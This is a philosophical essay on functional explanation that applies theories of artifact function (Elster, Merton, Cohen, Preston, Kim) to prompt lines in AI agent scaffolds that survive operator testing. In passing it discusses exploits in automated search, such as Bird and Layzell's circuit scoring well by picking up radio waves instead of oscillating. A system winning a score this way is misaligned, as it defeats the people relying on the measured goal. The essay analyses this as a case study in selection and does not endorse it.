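Preston calls a function that no example of a thing has ever performed a *phantom function*. Amulets are one example, and insect zappers may be another. People buy zappers to reduce mosquito numbers, but there is evidence that zappers do this poorly. AIDE² produced a similar case in a scaffold. The rule for avoiding lucky solutions never changed the agent's choice in later replays. A theory that ties functions to past performance cannot easily explain such cases, while an intention theory can.

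Preston has given two answers. In 1998 she said that people are wrong about zappers, whose function is to kill the other insects that they do kill. In 2013 she said that a thing's proper function is the effect that best explains why people use and reproduce it, even if it never has that effect. Warding off spirits is then a proper function of amulets. But this makes the theory depend on people's beliefs again, because amulets can't ward off spirits and persist only because people believe that they do.

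Phantom functions also arise when an operator is mistaken about why a change worked. Suppose the operator thinks the three-fault limit makes the reviewer more accurate. In fact the reviewer's accuracy has not changed, and the score rises because the coder stops rewriting working code. On an intention theory, the limit is for making the reviewer more accurate, which it fails to do. On Graham's definition of selected functions, it is for protecting working code. On Preston's later view, it may be for both, if the operator kept it partly because of the false belief and partly because of the score. The ICE theory allows the operator to ascribe the false function only if the operator can justify the belief, and a higher team score alone is weak evidence that the reviewer has become more accurate.

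### Verdicts on the three versions

The table shows whether protecting working code is a function of the reviewer's line as well as a causal role. It assumes that the protection raised the score and that the operator has since kept and used the line.

| Theory | Intended | Recognised | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention (Thomasson, Neander) | Yes | Yes, if the intention at the time of keeping counts | No |
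| Millikan | Yes, derived and direct | Yes, direct | Yes, direct |
| Preston | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Houkes and Vermaas | Yes, if the operator passes the reason on | Yes, on the same terms, after the discovery | No |
| Eaton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graham | Yes, from design and selection | Yes, from selection and perhaps redesign | Yes, from selection |
| Garson | Yes, from the intention | Yes, after the discovery | Unclear |
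| Artiga | Yes, a paradigm case | Yes, a paradigm case after the discovery | Marginal at best |

The theorists can all accept that the line has this function in the intended version, though for different reasons. They mostly agree about the recognised version too, but a strict intention theorist might count only what the operator had in mind when writing the line. They disagree about the blind version because they disagree about whether an effect can be an artifact's function if nobody has ever had it in mind. They can still agree on whether the operator wanted a higher score and whether the test was a form of selection.

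The answer affects whether the line counts as having failed. Suppose an update causes the coder to start rewriting working code again but also makes it faster, so the team's score stays the same. The line has failed if protecting working code is one of its functions, but it may not have if its only function is to raise the score.

Many of the standard examples, such as carabiners, telephones and phonographs, do not test this assumption. They show that users can overrule a maker, but those users know what they are using the thing for. The Basset's ears and the totem pole are better tests because their effects may have helped to preserve them without anyone noticing. These cases favour the selection theories only if the effects really did help. Elster's conditions for functional explanation are meant to guard against assuming that an effect helped just because it is useful.

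## The demand for a feedback mechanism

Social scientists have often explained a practice by what it does for society, though many now avoid doing so openly. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous examples: Durkheim claimed that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx thought that the state served the interests of the ruling class. Such explanations usually attribute purposes to society or a social group. No individual need have these purposes, so it is hard to see how they could bring anything about. Durkheim may be a poor example, because according to *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025), he treated the cause of a practice and its function as separate questions and took care not to assume that the division of labour arose to create solidarity.

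Later sociologists, above all Talcott Parsons, compared society to a living body whose institutions meet its needs. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, reports the objection that an organism dies when its organs fail, whereas societies rarely end so abruptly. On this view, a society's need to survive explains little about its institutions. Critics also thought the comparison favoured the status quo, because reform looks dangerous if every institution is a vital organ.

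A more basic problem is that effects come after their causes. The good results of a practice can't explain why it persists unless some mechanism makes those results cause the practice to continue. In biology, that mechanism is natural selection. Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, argues that societies have no general equivalent. He accepts that functional explanation is sometimes useful in sociology, but says that a sociologist has to show in each case that a practice has a function, while a biologist may assume that a feature of an organism has one until somebody shows otherwise.

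### Elster's five conditions

In 1979 Elster set out what a sociologist would have to show. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, gives the list. In slightly simplified wording, an effect Y explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X, as its function for a group Z, if and only if:

1. Y is an effect of X;
2. Y benefits Z;
3. the people who produce X do not intend Y;
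4. the people in Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it;
5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

In the coding example, X is the line that limits the reviewer to three faults, and the obvious candidate for Y is that the coder leaves working code alone. Z has to be the operator, because the loop must pass through Z and the operator decides whether the line stays. The example assumes that X causes Y, so the first condition is met.

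It is harder to say whether the effect benefits the operator in Elster's sense. He defines a benefit as a local maximum of something that the members of Z always want more of. The operator always wants a higher score, but has compared the three-fault limit only with no limit. A limit of two or four might score higher, in which case three would not be a local maximum. Ylikoski thinks this requirement is too strong. Selection explains why one thing is there instead of the alternatives that actually competed with it, so the scaffold only has to have done better with the line than without it.

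Ylikoski also doubts that any person or group has to benefit. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which an air force makes suicide flights that inspire reckless young civilians to enlist and make more of them. The flights continue because of this effect, though nobody gains from them. Exploits in scaffold search can persist in the same way. When Bird and Layzell's search favoured a circuit that picked up radio waves, the researchers got a high score but no oscillator. On Elster's definition, whether they benefited depends on whether they wanted the score or the oscillator. The same feedback preserved the circuit either way, so requiring a benefit adds little to requiring that the effect help X to persist.

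*What Functions Explain* describes the worry that, without natural selection, a trait's benefit might have nothing to do with how the trait came about. For example, a prompt line that shortens reports may make the logs easier for the operator to read, but if the operator looks only at the score, this benefit doesn't help keep the line in the prompt.

### The loop in operator iteration

Elster's main complaint is that functional explanations usually take the feedback loop for granted. In the blind version of the coding example, every step of the loop is known. The coder's restraint raises the score, the higher score leads the operator to keep the line, and the next version of the scaffold contains a copy of it.

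The usual social example, the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, is much less clear. Anthropologists explain the persistence of these ceremonies by their effect on group cohesion, but the explanation needs a mechanism by which cohesion keeps the ceremonies going. Ylikoski points out that several mechanisms may have operated at different times. Some Hopi may have noticed the effect and kept the ceremonies because of it, and later generations may have forgotten that reason. Those who noticed may also have been too few, or of too low a status, to influence the outcome. A scaffold, by contrast, usually has one operator, who can record the date and result of each test.

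An experimenter could run the same search twice, keeping the variants with the highest scores in the first run and breaking the feedback loop in the second by keeping variants at random. If lines that protect working code accumulated equally in both runs, the scores would not explain their presence.

In Elster's simplified picture of natural selection, a machine receives small random changes and accepts or rejects each one, using criteria that change every time it accepts one. Some search programs closely match this picture. In AIDE², for example, each accepted rewrite raised the standard for the next, though the changes were not random and could be large.

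Elster thinks people can also do things that natural selection can't, such as turning down an improvement now to get a better one later. He adds that engineers learn from failures, while evolution does not. Operators can do both, and ADIAS keeps a record of failed repairs to learn from. These abilities make the search more efficient, and the feedback loop remains as long as scores still influence which lines stay.

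An operator who tests every change knows that scores can keep lines in a scaffold, but needs further tests to know that a particular effect kept a line there. Elster excuses biologists from showing the feedback in each case because the theory of evolution ensures that some mechanism exists. Ylikoski objects that even biologists should not have this exemption, since natural selection does not explain every trait. Scaffolds support his objection, because a useless line can survive a test by luck, so surviving a test does not prove that a line has a function.

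### Manifest and latent functions

The conditions that exclude intended and recognised effects come from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) wanted to stop sociologists from confusing people's motives with the consequences of their actions. He defined functions as consequences that help a person, group or system to adjust or adapt. A function is manifest if the participants intended it, and latent if they neither intended nor recognised it. For example, the manifest purpose of the Hopi ceremonies is to bring rain, which they cannot do, but a latent function may be to strengthen the group's identity by bringing its scattered members together.

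Merton also discusses the Hawthorne studies, which began by testing how lighting affected the output of workers at the Western Electric company. The investigators concentrated on such questions for about two and a half years. Output rose both in the group whose lighting they changed and in a control group whose lighting stayed the same. They examined only later how taking part in an experiment affected the workers' views of themselves and their relations with one another. Merton says the investigators had at first worked merely as "engineers". The blind operator similarly has a record of the change and the score but not of what happened in between. The control group at least showed the Hawthorne investigators that lighting did not explain the rise. An operator who compares today's score with last month's may lack such a check, because the supplier could have updated the model in the meantime.

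Elster treats explanation by intended effects as ordinary intentional explanation and reserves functional explanation for the remaining cases. On that view, whether the coding example allows a functional explanation depends on which effect is Y. The operator intended and saw the higher score in all three versions, so the score cannot supply one. The coder's new restraint in the blind version could, because nobody intended or noticed it. Under Elster's wording, the restraint would still qualify if the operator noticed it but didn't connect it with the line.

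So if a benefit only has to improve on the actual alternative, the blind version meets all five conditions. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that very few explanations can, because a recurrent effect is hardly ever both unintended and unrecognised by everyone. That seems right for ceremonies, where every participant can see what happens to the group. It may be less true of scaffolds, where much of the behaviour appears only in logs that people may never read.

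Elster's conditions apply to Y, and they don't require every later step in the loop to be unintended or unrecognised as well. So they can still be met if the restraint influences the operator only through the score, which the operator did want. A loop that passes through people will normally include decisions they make for reasons. Whether the wish for a higher score already explains the line's survival is a separate question.

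### Intended and recognised effects

Merton's two terms leave out some cases. An operator can intend an effect without recognising that it occurred, or recognise an effect that nobody intended. The table shows all four combinations for the coding example.

| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Manifest: the higher score in every version, and the coder's restraint in the intended version if the logs confirm it | The operator writes the line to protect working code, sees the score rise and never checks why |
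| Not intended | The coder's restraint in the recognised version, once the operator finds it in the logs | Latent: the coder's restraint in the blind version |

According to Jackson, people may recognise that an institution has a desirable effect they did not plan, and then deliberately keep the institution. He calls this a hybrid between manifest and latent functions.

Ylikoski thinks that effects that are intended but never recognised matter little for functional explanation, because he associates them with single actions, whereas functions concern regular patterns. They may matter more in scaffolds, because an operator can write a line once and never check it, and it can affect thousands of runs. The operator's belief explains why the line was written, but the line survives the test only because the coder does leave working code alone. If the belief had been false and the score had stayed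 at 41, the operator would probably have removed the line.

Ylikoski's general criticism is that Elster follows Merton in treating two distinctions as one. Even "unintended" covers several states of mind. Suppose the operator limits the reviewer to three faults to save tokens. The operator may have expected the coder to rewrite less and counted this as a small advantage, may have expected it but ignored it, or may never have thought of it. The effect is unintended in all three cases, but it surprises the operator only in the last.

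An operator can also intend an effect that a different part of the scaffold ends up producing. Suppose the operator tells the coder to leave working code alone, and the coder ignores the instruction. The three-fault limit, which the operator added to save tokens, produces the restraint instead. Elster's list rules out a functional explanation of the limit because the operator intended the restraint, even though that intention doesn't explain why the limit is there. Ylikoski suggests an amended condition, that nobody intends to bring about Y *by way of X*. This correctly leaves a functional explanation open, since the operator didn't add the limit to produce the restraint.

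Ylikoski thinks even the amended condition is unnecessary, and illustrates this with Morris Fiorina's explanation of the growth of the American federal bureaucracy. As government agencies grow, citizens have more trouble with them and ask their members of Congress for help. Helping wins votes but takes time away from legislation and oversight, so Congress leaves more to the agencies, which grow further. This loop works whether or not the members of Congress understand it. If they discovered it and began using it deliberately, the agencies might grow faster, but the explanation would keep the same basic form. He concludes that recognising an effect makes no causal difference unless it changes what people try to do. Similarly, if a colleague notices the line's effect in the logs but has no say over the prompt, the line still survives for the same reason.

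Elster does have a category, *filter explanation*, for some recognised effects. In his example, scientists apply for military money to do research they would have done anyway, and the US Department of Defense approves only some of the applications. The resulting mix of research suits the military, though no scientist intended that. Elster says this could be called artificial selection. Ylikoski disagrees, because the Department chooses projects by the results it expects, whereas artificial selection works on actual results.

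By that standard, operator iteration is a better case of artificial selection than Elster's own example, since the operator keeps a variant after seeing how it performed. Like research funding, automated search separates producing variants from selecting them. A rewriting model produces the variants, and a fixed rule determines which survive based on a measured score, whereas the Department chooses based on a proposal.

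Ylikoski would replace Merton's distinction with a simpler one. Functional explanations refer to actual effects, intentional explanations to anticipated effects, and an explanation can refer to both. In the intended version, the operator wrote the line for an effect they expected it to have and kept it for an effect it had. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reach a similar position by treating design mainly as a source of variation, which selection then retains or discards. They call the restriction to latent functions "an enormous mistake", partly because it protects weak claims from refutation. If the supposed beneficiaries say they know of no such effect, a defender can reply that they wouldn't notice a latent function.

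Without the restriction, the blind version is less special, but it is still a useful test case because no belief about the coder's restraint could have caused the operator to keep the line.

### Cohen's defence of explanation without a mechanism

Cohen had interpreted Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, and he thought Elster was wrong to demand a mechanism every time. In a published exchange between Cohen and Singer, Cohen mentions that Elster's review of his book and his own reply would appear together in *Political Studies* in 1980. On his account, something exists because it tends to have a certain kind of effect. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of a chapter by Elster, gives the form of law that Cohen had in mind:

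If (if A, then B), then A.

Under a law of this kind, A comes to exist where it would bring about B. Someone can have evidence for such a law from many cases without knowing how it works. A naturalist before Darwin might reasonably have concluded that birds have light bones because light bones help them fly.

The same reasoning could apply to scaffolds. Suppose a researcher collects several hundred public scaffolds that contain a coder and a reviewer, tests each with and without a limit on the reviewer's reports, and finds that developers nearly always included a limit where it protects working code and rarely did where it makes no difference. Cohen would say the researcher has good reason to think the limits are there because they protect working code, even without knowing whether the developers planned this, noticed it or just followed their scores. Being able to infer this without a record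 of the developers' reasons would be useful, since they document so few of their prompt changes.

Elster answers that some third factor may cause the correlation. Suppose one popular model tends to rewrite everything, and its supplier publishes a sample scaffold with a three-fault limit that somebody included to save tokens. Teams that use the model copy the sample. The limit then appears mostly where it protects working code, although nobody has kept it because of that effect, even unknowingly. The functional explanation would therefore be false even though the researcher had found a real pattern.

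This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the pattern as proof. But third factors also produce misleading correlations in ordinary causal research, and Ylikoski complains that Elster does not always demand a specified mechanism there. The researcher could use the usual remedies, such as comparing teams that use the same model or searching version histories for teams that deleted the limit and later restored it. Cohen is right that a pattern can justify a provisional belief before anyone knows the mechanism. But researchers studying scaffolds have less excuse for stopping there, because the version histories may still exist.

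Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, thinks Elster's approach actually supports functional explanation better than Cohen's. Elster explains by mechanisms and Cohen by laws, and Schwartz argues that appealing to laws cannot adequately account for functional explanation. Operator iteration fits this diagnosis well, because nobody knows a general law about which prompts survive, but operators can often find out how a particular prompt survived.

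### Virtual selection

Nobody has tested the limit in the sample scaffold, so its effect on working code has not helped to keep it there. Suppose, however, that one team has a regression test for damage to working code. If somebody deleted the limit, the test would lead the operator to restore it.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that one can legitimately explain why a pattern is robust and reliable without explaining why it emerged or has been sustained. He attributes this kind of robustness to virtual selection, which would act if something disturbed the pattern but may never have acted so far. The "black box" in his title refers to the complaint that functionalists cannot say what mechanism connects an effect with the survival of the thing that produces it. For agent scaffolds, the mechanism is a test and an operator who responds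 when the test fails.

The limit's resilience depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the team solves 47% of tasks with the limit and 41% without it, and the operator investigates only when the score falls by at least two standard errors. On 100 tasks, that is a fall of at least 14 points. If the runs are independent, losing the limit would produce a fall that large only about one time in seven. On 1,600 tasks, two standard errors is 3.5 points, and the operator would notice the loss about 92% of the time. A test that checks directly for damage to working code, and that the team normally passes almost every time, could detect the loss with far fewer tasks.

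This account also doesn't explain why the limit is in the prompt, which is due to copying, or why it has lasted until now if nobody has tried to remove it. Protecting working code is not yet a selected effect of the limit, because a selected effect requires actual past selection. If somebody deletes the limit and the operator restores it after a failed test, the restored line has been selected for protecting working code, and that effect helps to explain why the line is there from then on.

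A rollback also restores more than the effect whose loss prompted it. If the operator goes back to last week's file, the protection of working code returns along with the word "three" and any by-products. All of them are resilient in the sense that they would come back. But only the loss of protection would trigger the rollback, so only protection explains why the rest are resilient.

Finally, the operator might not restore the line. In the recognised version, the operator knows that the coder's restraint matters and could get it back with a different instruction or with software that blocks changes to working code, so the restraint is more resilient than the line that first produced it. In the blind version, the operator knows only that the score has fallen. Going back to the old file would restore the restraint, but a faster coder that still damaged working code would serve the operator's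 aim equally well if it brought the score back to 47.

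## Whether the designers' intentions leave selection nothing to explain

Even the blind operator intentionally keeps the version with the higher score. A defender of the design view can accept that the line meets Elster's conditions and still say that this decision fully explains why the line is there. On this view, the operator's intention pre-empts selection, leaving it nothing to explain.

### The pre-emption argument

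The argument has three premises.

1. The line is in the scaffold because an operator chose to keep it.
2. What explains a choice is the chooser's aim, together with the chooser's beliefs about how to achieve it.
3. Once the aim and beliefs have explained the choice, the line's effect on the coder explains nothing further.

A selected effect of the line has to explain why the line is there. If all three are true, the coder's restraint doesn't explain this, so it would not be a selected effect.

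The comparison with biology seems to support the argument. Biologists need natural selection to explain why hearts and wings look designed, because nobody designed them. A scaffold has a designer, so its design doesn't need that explanation. Developers also often know why they are making a change. Anthropic's developers, for example, saw sub-agents duplicating one another's searches and wrote instructions to stop it, so they can explain why those instructions are there.

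The operator also sets the test, choosing the tasks and deciding what counts as solving them. On this view, the blind operator is like a gardener who sows mixed seed and pulls up every plant that doesn't flower blue. The blue flower bed is still the gardener's doing, even if the gardener knows nothing about pigments.

### What the operator chose

Many lines in a scaffold don't fit the first premise because nobody ever considered removing them. They don't support the breeding view either, because their effects don't explain why they survived.

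The argument is harder to apply to search programs. In AIDE², a fixed rule kept seven of 99 rewrites, and no person chose among them. People chose the rule, so a defender could change the premise to say that an operator chose a procedure that kept the line. But they chose the rule before any of the rewrites existed, so they were not choosing this line over another.

When a person does decide, they usually choose between whole versions, which may differ in several ways at once. An operator who keeps a package of changes has chosen each line in it only as part of the package.

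### Thin and specific aims

The second premise covers aims that differ greatly in how specific they are. "Stop the coder from rewriting working code" is specific, because it includes the effect that the line turns out to have. "Keep whatever scores higher" is much more general, since it includes no effect on the coder and any version that scores higher satisfies it.

A thin aim, such as a high score, explains why the operator kept a high-scoring version, but not why that version contained a particular line. The operator had the same aim for the versions it dropped. Someone who knew only AIDE²'s selection rule and that it kept seven of 99 rewrites could give each rewrite about a 7% chance of being kept. To make a better prediction, they would need to know the rewrites' grades, and to understand those grades, they would need to know what the rewrites did.

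Philosophers call a question of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. In Alan Garfinkel's well-known example, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. "Why is the line there?" also combines several questions. The table gives the answers for the blind version.

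| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the operator keep a high-scoring version rather than a cheap one? | The operator wanted a high score. |
| Why did the operator keep the version with the limit rather than the one without it? | The operator wanted a high score, and the limit raised the score by making the coder leave working code alone. |
| Why did the operator try a limit on faults rather than some other change? | The operator had a hunch, or wanted to save tokens. |
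| Why does a short list of faults make the coder leave working code alone? | This is how the model responds to such a list. |

A defender of the argument can reply that the second premise also mentions beliefs. The operator believed that the version with the limit had scored higher, and this belief distinguishes the two versions. But the operator believed it because the team had solved 47 tasks, and the team solved 47 because the coder left working code alone. The effect influenced the decision through the belief, so the belief doesn't replace the effect as an explanation, just as a thermostat's reading doesn't replace the cold as an explanation of why the heating came on.

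The argument is stronger when the operator's aim is specific. In the intended version, the operator's aim and expectation explain why the operator wrote the line. But they don't fully explain why the line stayed if the operator would have removed it after a bad result.

Sometimes the aim does pre-empt the effect. Suppose customers read the reviewer's reports, and management limits each report to three faults. The operator adds a line setting this limit and runs the test as a formality. The coder's restraint raises the score to 47, but the operator would have kept the line at any score. So the aim pre-empts the effect only when the decision to keep a change doesn't depend on the test result, and operators who test their changes usually want the result to matter.

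### Whether the function is borrowed

Defenders of the design view can reply that even if the coder's restraint explains why the line survived, it counts as useful only because the operator wants programming tasks solved. If the operator had wanted the shortest possible computing time, some other effect would have determined which lines stayed in the prompt. On this view, the restraint has a function, but that function derives from the operator's aim.

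The operator does set the standard, as the rejoinder says, but that doesn't determine which effects will meet it. A cold climate favours thick fur, which might be a handicap in a warmer one, yet keeping an animal warm is still a function of its fur. The designer can answer that, unlike a climate, an operator wants something, so only the operator's standard can make an effect good or bad for someone. That difference is real, but it concerns whether the effect is worth having and doesn't change the explanation of the line's survival.

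Exploits show more clearly that a trait's function can differ from the designers' aim. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, but their circuit won because it picked up radio waves. This did nothing to further their aim, so its function can't have come from that aim. A defender could say that the function came from the score instead, but then it no longer comes from what the designers were trying to make.

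The rejoinder also requires giving up the third premise. If the restraint has a borrowed function that helps explain why the line is there, then the operator's aim still leaves something for that function to explain.

### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

A defender of the third premise could turn to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. McIntyre (2002), in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*, reports Kim's view that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". Kim did not define "complete" or "independent" in general terms, but used cases to clarify them. His main case was human behaviour, which people explain by a person's reasons and physiologists explain by processes in the body. Kim said that if the explanation by reasons reduces to the physiological one, there is really only one explanation.

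In the blind version, the event to be explained is the operator's decision to keep the line. The defender would say that the operator wanted a higher score and believed the new version had one, and that this completely explains the decision. Explaining the decision by the line's effect would then be either redundant or the same explanation in other words.

But the two explanations are not independent. The coder's restraint influenced the decision by raising the score that the operator saw, so the explanations describe different stages of one causal process. Similarly, a burst dam and the storm that burst it can both explain a flood. Neither explanation of the decision reduces to the other, because the coder's behaviour isn't made up of the operator's beliefs. Kim's principle could exclude the effect only if the operator's aim explained the decision without it, as in the case where management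 had ordered the limit.

The principle could also undermine the design view. McIntyre reports that Kim applied it to everyday psychology and neuroscience, which are both offered as explanations of the same behaviour, and concluded that only one could be kept, which he thought should be neuroscience. A defender of the design view who uses the principle against selection therefore needs to explain why it doesn't also rule out explanations based on the operator's reasons, since the pre-emption argument depends on them.

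Several philosophers reject the principle itself. McIntyre thinks Kim assumes that each event has only one correct description, whereas people often value explanations of the same thing at several levels. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the principle needs a further assumption about what makes two explanations different, and that both ways of defending this assumption are implausible. She would replace the principle with a much weaker one.

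One common reply to Kim, and the one behind the contrastive questions above, is that the two supposed rivals explain different things. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, examined several versions of this reply and found none of the standard ones entirely successful, so the case against pre-emption should not rest on this reply alone. A simpler point in its support is that the restraint came before the decision and helped to cause it, which holds even if there is only one thing to explain.

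### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Pettit used the idea of a program explanation to defend explaining the same event at several levels. In one of their examples, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. A particular group of molecules struck the glass and broke it, but the boiling temperature is also a good explanation, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost certain to break the glass. They say the temperature "programs" for the crack and the molecules produce it.

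Suppose twenty teams, working separately, each add a limit to their reviewer's reports and keep it. Some operators read the logs, others looked only at the score, and one kept the limit after a colleague praised how well the team now worked. Each decision has its own history of beliefs and conversations, but the fact that the limit protects working code explains why such different histories led to the same result. If one operator had been on holiday, a replacement would probably have kept the limit too.

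The operator's aim can also program for a result. Because the operator wants higher scores, some high-scoring version is likely to survive, whichever it turns out to be. The line's effect makes it likely that this version will survive. Both explanations can be true, and the breeding view needs only the second.

In a single scaffold, the breeding view doesn't need program explanation, which Jackson and Pettit used to show how something could explain an event without producing it. The coder's restraint is a more ordinary cause, because it happens in particular runs and those runs produce the score.

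Business firms are a closer parallel than flasks. Pettit mentions economists who explain firms' decision-making procedures by saying that these procedures increase profits and that the most profitable firms survive in a competitive market. He considers this one of the few functional explanations in social science that an account of selection can support. The people who run these firms presumably want profits and choose their procedures on purpose. But the owners of bankrupt firms wanted profits too, so wanting profits can't explain why some procedures are common among the survivors and others are not.

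### Results of human action without human design

The pre-emption argument may seem convincing because intentional actions so often have their intended results. Edna Ullmann-Margalit studied explanations of social patterns that are instead the "result of human action but not of human design". *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987) discusses her main example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, 35 black and 35 white, live in a row in random order. Each wants not to be in a minority among nine houses, their own and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place where they would be satisfied. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied, and the row has divided into six segregated clusters that nobody was trying to create.

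Every move in the model is intentional, so intentions about one thing can explain a pattern in another. This partly supports the design view, since the model involves no selection, and the residents' desires and the layout of the row are enough to explain the clusters. A defender of the design view could say the same about the blind operator, whose wish for a higher score, given the circumstances, led to a coder that leaves working code alone.

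Curren says that desires explain the residents' choices only together with their situations, and that people never achieve only what they set out to do. In the blind version, the phrase "given the circumstances" covers the fact that the line restrained the coder and so raised the score. An explanation that lists all the circumstances therefore has to mention the effect that the pre-emption argument was meant to leave out.

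Ullmann-Margalit distinguished explanations of this kind, which add up many people's separate actions, from "functional-evolutionary" ones, in which a process like natural selection retains the institutions that best serve their role. She thought the first kind explains how a pattern emerged and the second explains why it continues. Curren doubts that the second kind works for societies and argues that any successful example would be a special case of the first. The distinction is still useful for scaffolds, because a line emerges when somebody writes it, for whatever reason, and continues because it survives tests.

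### The wheel experiment

An experiment on people provides the best evidence on whether a thing can improve without anyone understanding why. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how, in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked participants to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle, because a wheel with its weight near the centre is easier to spin, and on whether the wheel was unbalanced in a way that helped it to start.

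The participants, students in France, worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next person in the chain received the last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each participant predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Fourteen chains worked this way. In another 14, participants also wrote down a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on.

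In the chains without theories, the average speed of the final wheel rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154, so the chains closed over 70% of the initial gap. Understanding didn't improve. The first participants got an average of 4.60 of the ten predictions right, and the fifth got 4.47. Guessing among the three possible answers would have got about 3.3 right.

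Passing on theories made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 participants who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that covered neither. A theory about one factor improved participants' predictions about that factor but worsened those about the other. Participants who inherited such theories also tried a narrower range of wheels. An operator who leaves a confident but incomplete explanation beside a line in a prompt could limit later operators in the same way.

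#### Criticism and replications

The strongest criticism concerns the test of understanding. Participants could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a first-person account by one of the researchers who repeated the experiment, suggests that people may have expected each answer to be right about equally often. They would then have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the pairs. This bias would lower scores in every generation, so it could shrink a measured rise in understanding but wouldn't by itself eliminate it.

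In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) report a replication that used a similar wheel, longer tests without that answer, and a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with speed. They conclude that the ability to reason about physical objects is important for improving technology.

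A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that wheels again became faster. The team also scored participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and the scores rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but results on the prediction test were not related to either theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pictures of wheels, whereas they had practised building them.

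This is good evidence that the original test missed some of what participants knew, but weaker evidence that understanding caused the improvement. In Gothenburg, everyone after the first generation received the previous person's theory, so a participant could write a better theory by copying. The calculated rise also excludes the fifth generation, in which quality fell. Högberg and colleagues attribute the fall to low motivation, since the last participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

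The participants weren't completely blind either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the experiment, points out that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none, and that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues also noted that participants didn't search at random.

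#### Retention without insight

The experiments suggest that people can keep and build on good arrangements without correctly understanding why they are good, though some grasp of the problem probably helps people find them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, says that this kind of improvement requires only that people copy successful solutions selectively. The selection need not be strict from one person to the next. In Gothenburg, one group of chains passed on each person's two best arrangements instead of the last two, and by the fourth and fifth generations its results were similar to those of the other chains.

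The chains also show how little a thin aim explains. The first participants had as much reason to want a fast wheel as the fifth, so that aim can't explain why the fifth built faster ones. The improvement came from the inherited arrangements, better understanding, or both. If Osiurak and colleagues are right that understanding grew, it accounts for part of the improvement. But participants gained at least some of that understanding by watching what earlier arrangements did, so the effects of those arrangements are still part of the explanation.

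An operator who looks only at scores is in a worse position than these students in one respect. They could watch the wheel roll.

### Recognition after the fact

Suppose the operator in the recognised version discovers the line's effect some time after the test. They keep the line on Monday because the score rose, and on Friday they read the logs and see that the coder has stopped rewriting working code. Until Friday, the line is there because of selection. After that, the operator also has its effect as a reason to keep it.

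The new reason need not change anything at first, but it matters when the operator faces a decision they would make differently if they looked only at the score. Suppose a new model makes the team faster at other things, so that it solves 47 tasks with or without the line. The blind operator might delete the line to shorten the prompt, while the operator who has read the logs might keep it because customers dislike finding that working code has changed. From then on, the line stays because of the operator's intention, even though it first survived because of its effect on the score.

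Curren offers a useful test for when an effect has become a matter of design. Ullmann-Margalit had counted an effect as undesigned only if nobody foresaw or intended it. Curren thinks this is too strict, because a farmer may foresee the price of beets, or try to change it, without being able to affect it. He requires only that no person or group have all three of foresight, an effort to bring about the effect and the power to do so. On Monday, the operator has power over the prompt but doesn't foresee the coder's restraint or aim at it. By the following week, the operator has all three.

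Late recognition can also make the pre-emption argument seem stronger than it is. After reading the logs, the operator may add a comment saying that the limit protects working code. Anyone who reads the file later will assume that somebody wrote the line for that purpose, so a selected line will look like a designed one unless the version history shows that the comment came later. The operator may also come to misremember writing the line for that purpose.

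The operator may also be wrong about what the limit does. Suppose the operator decides from a few logs that it makes the reviewer more accurate, and keeps it for that reason after the score has stopped depending on it. The operator is then keeping the limit because of a false belief, even though it passed the first test because of its original effect.

### Two counterfactual tests

We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the operator would have kept the line if it had not had the effect, and whether they would have kept it without knowing of the effect or without believing in it. Both questions are about keeping the line, since the reasons for writing it may be quite different.

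| Without the effect | Without the knowledge or belief | What keeps the line |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Kept | Selection for the effect, through the score |
| Dropped | Dropped | The operator's knowledge of a real effect |
| Kept | Dropped | The operator's belief, which may be false |
| Kept | Kept | Something else; the effect is a by-product |

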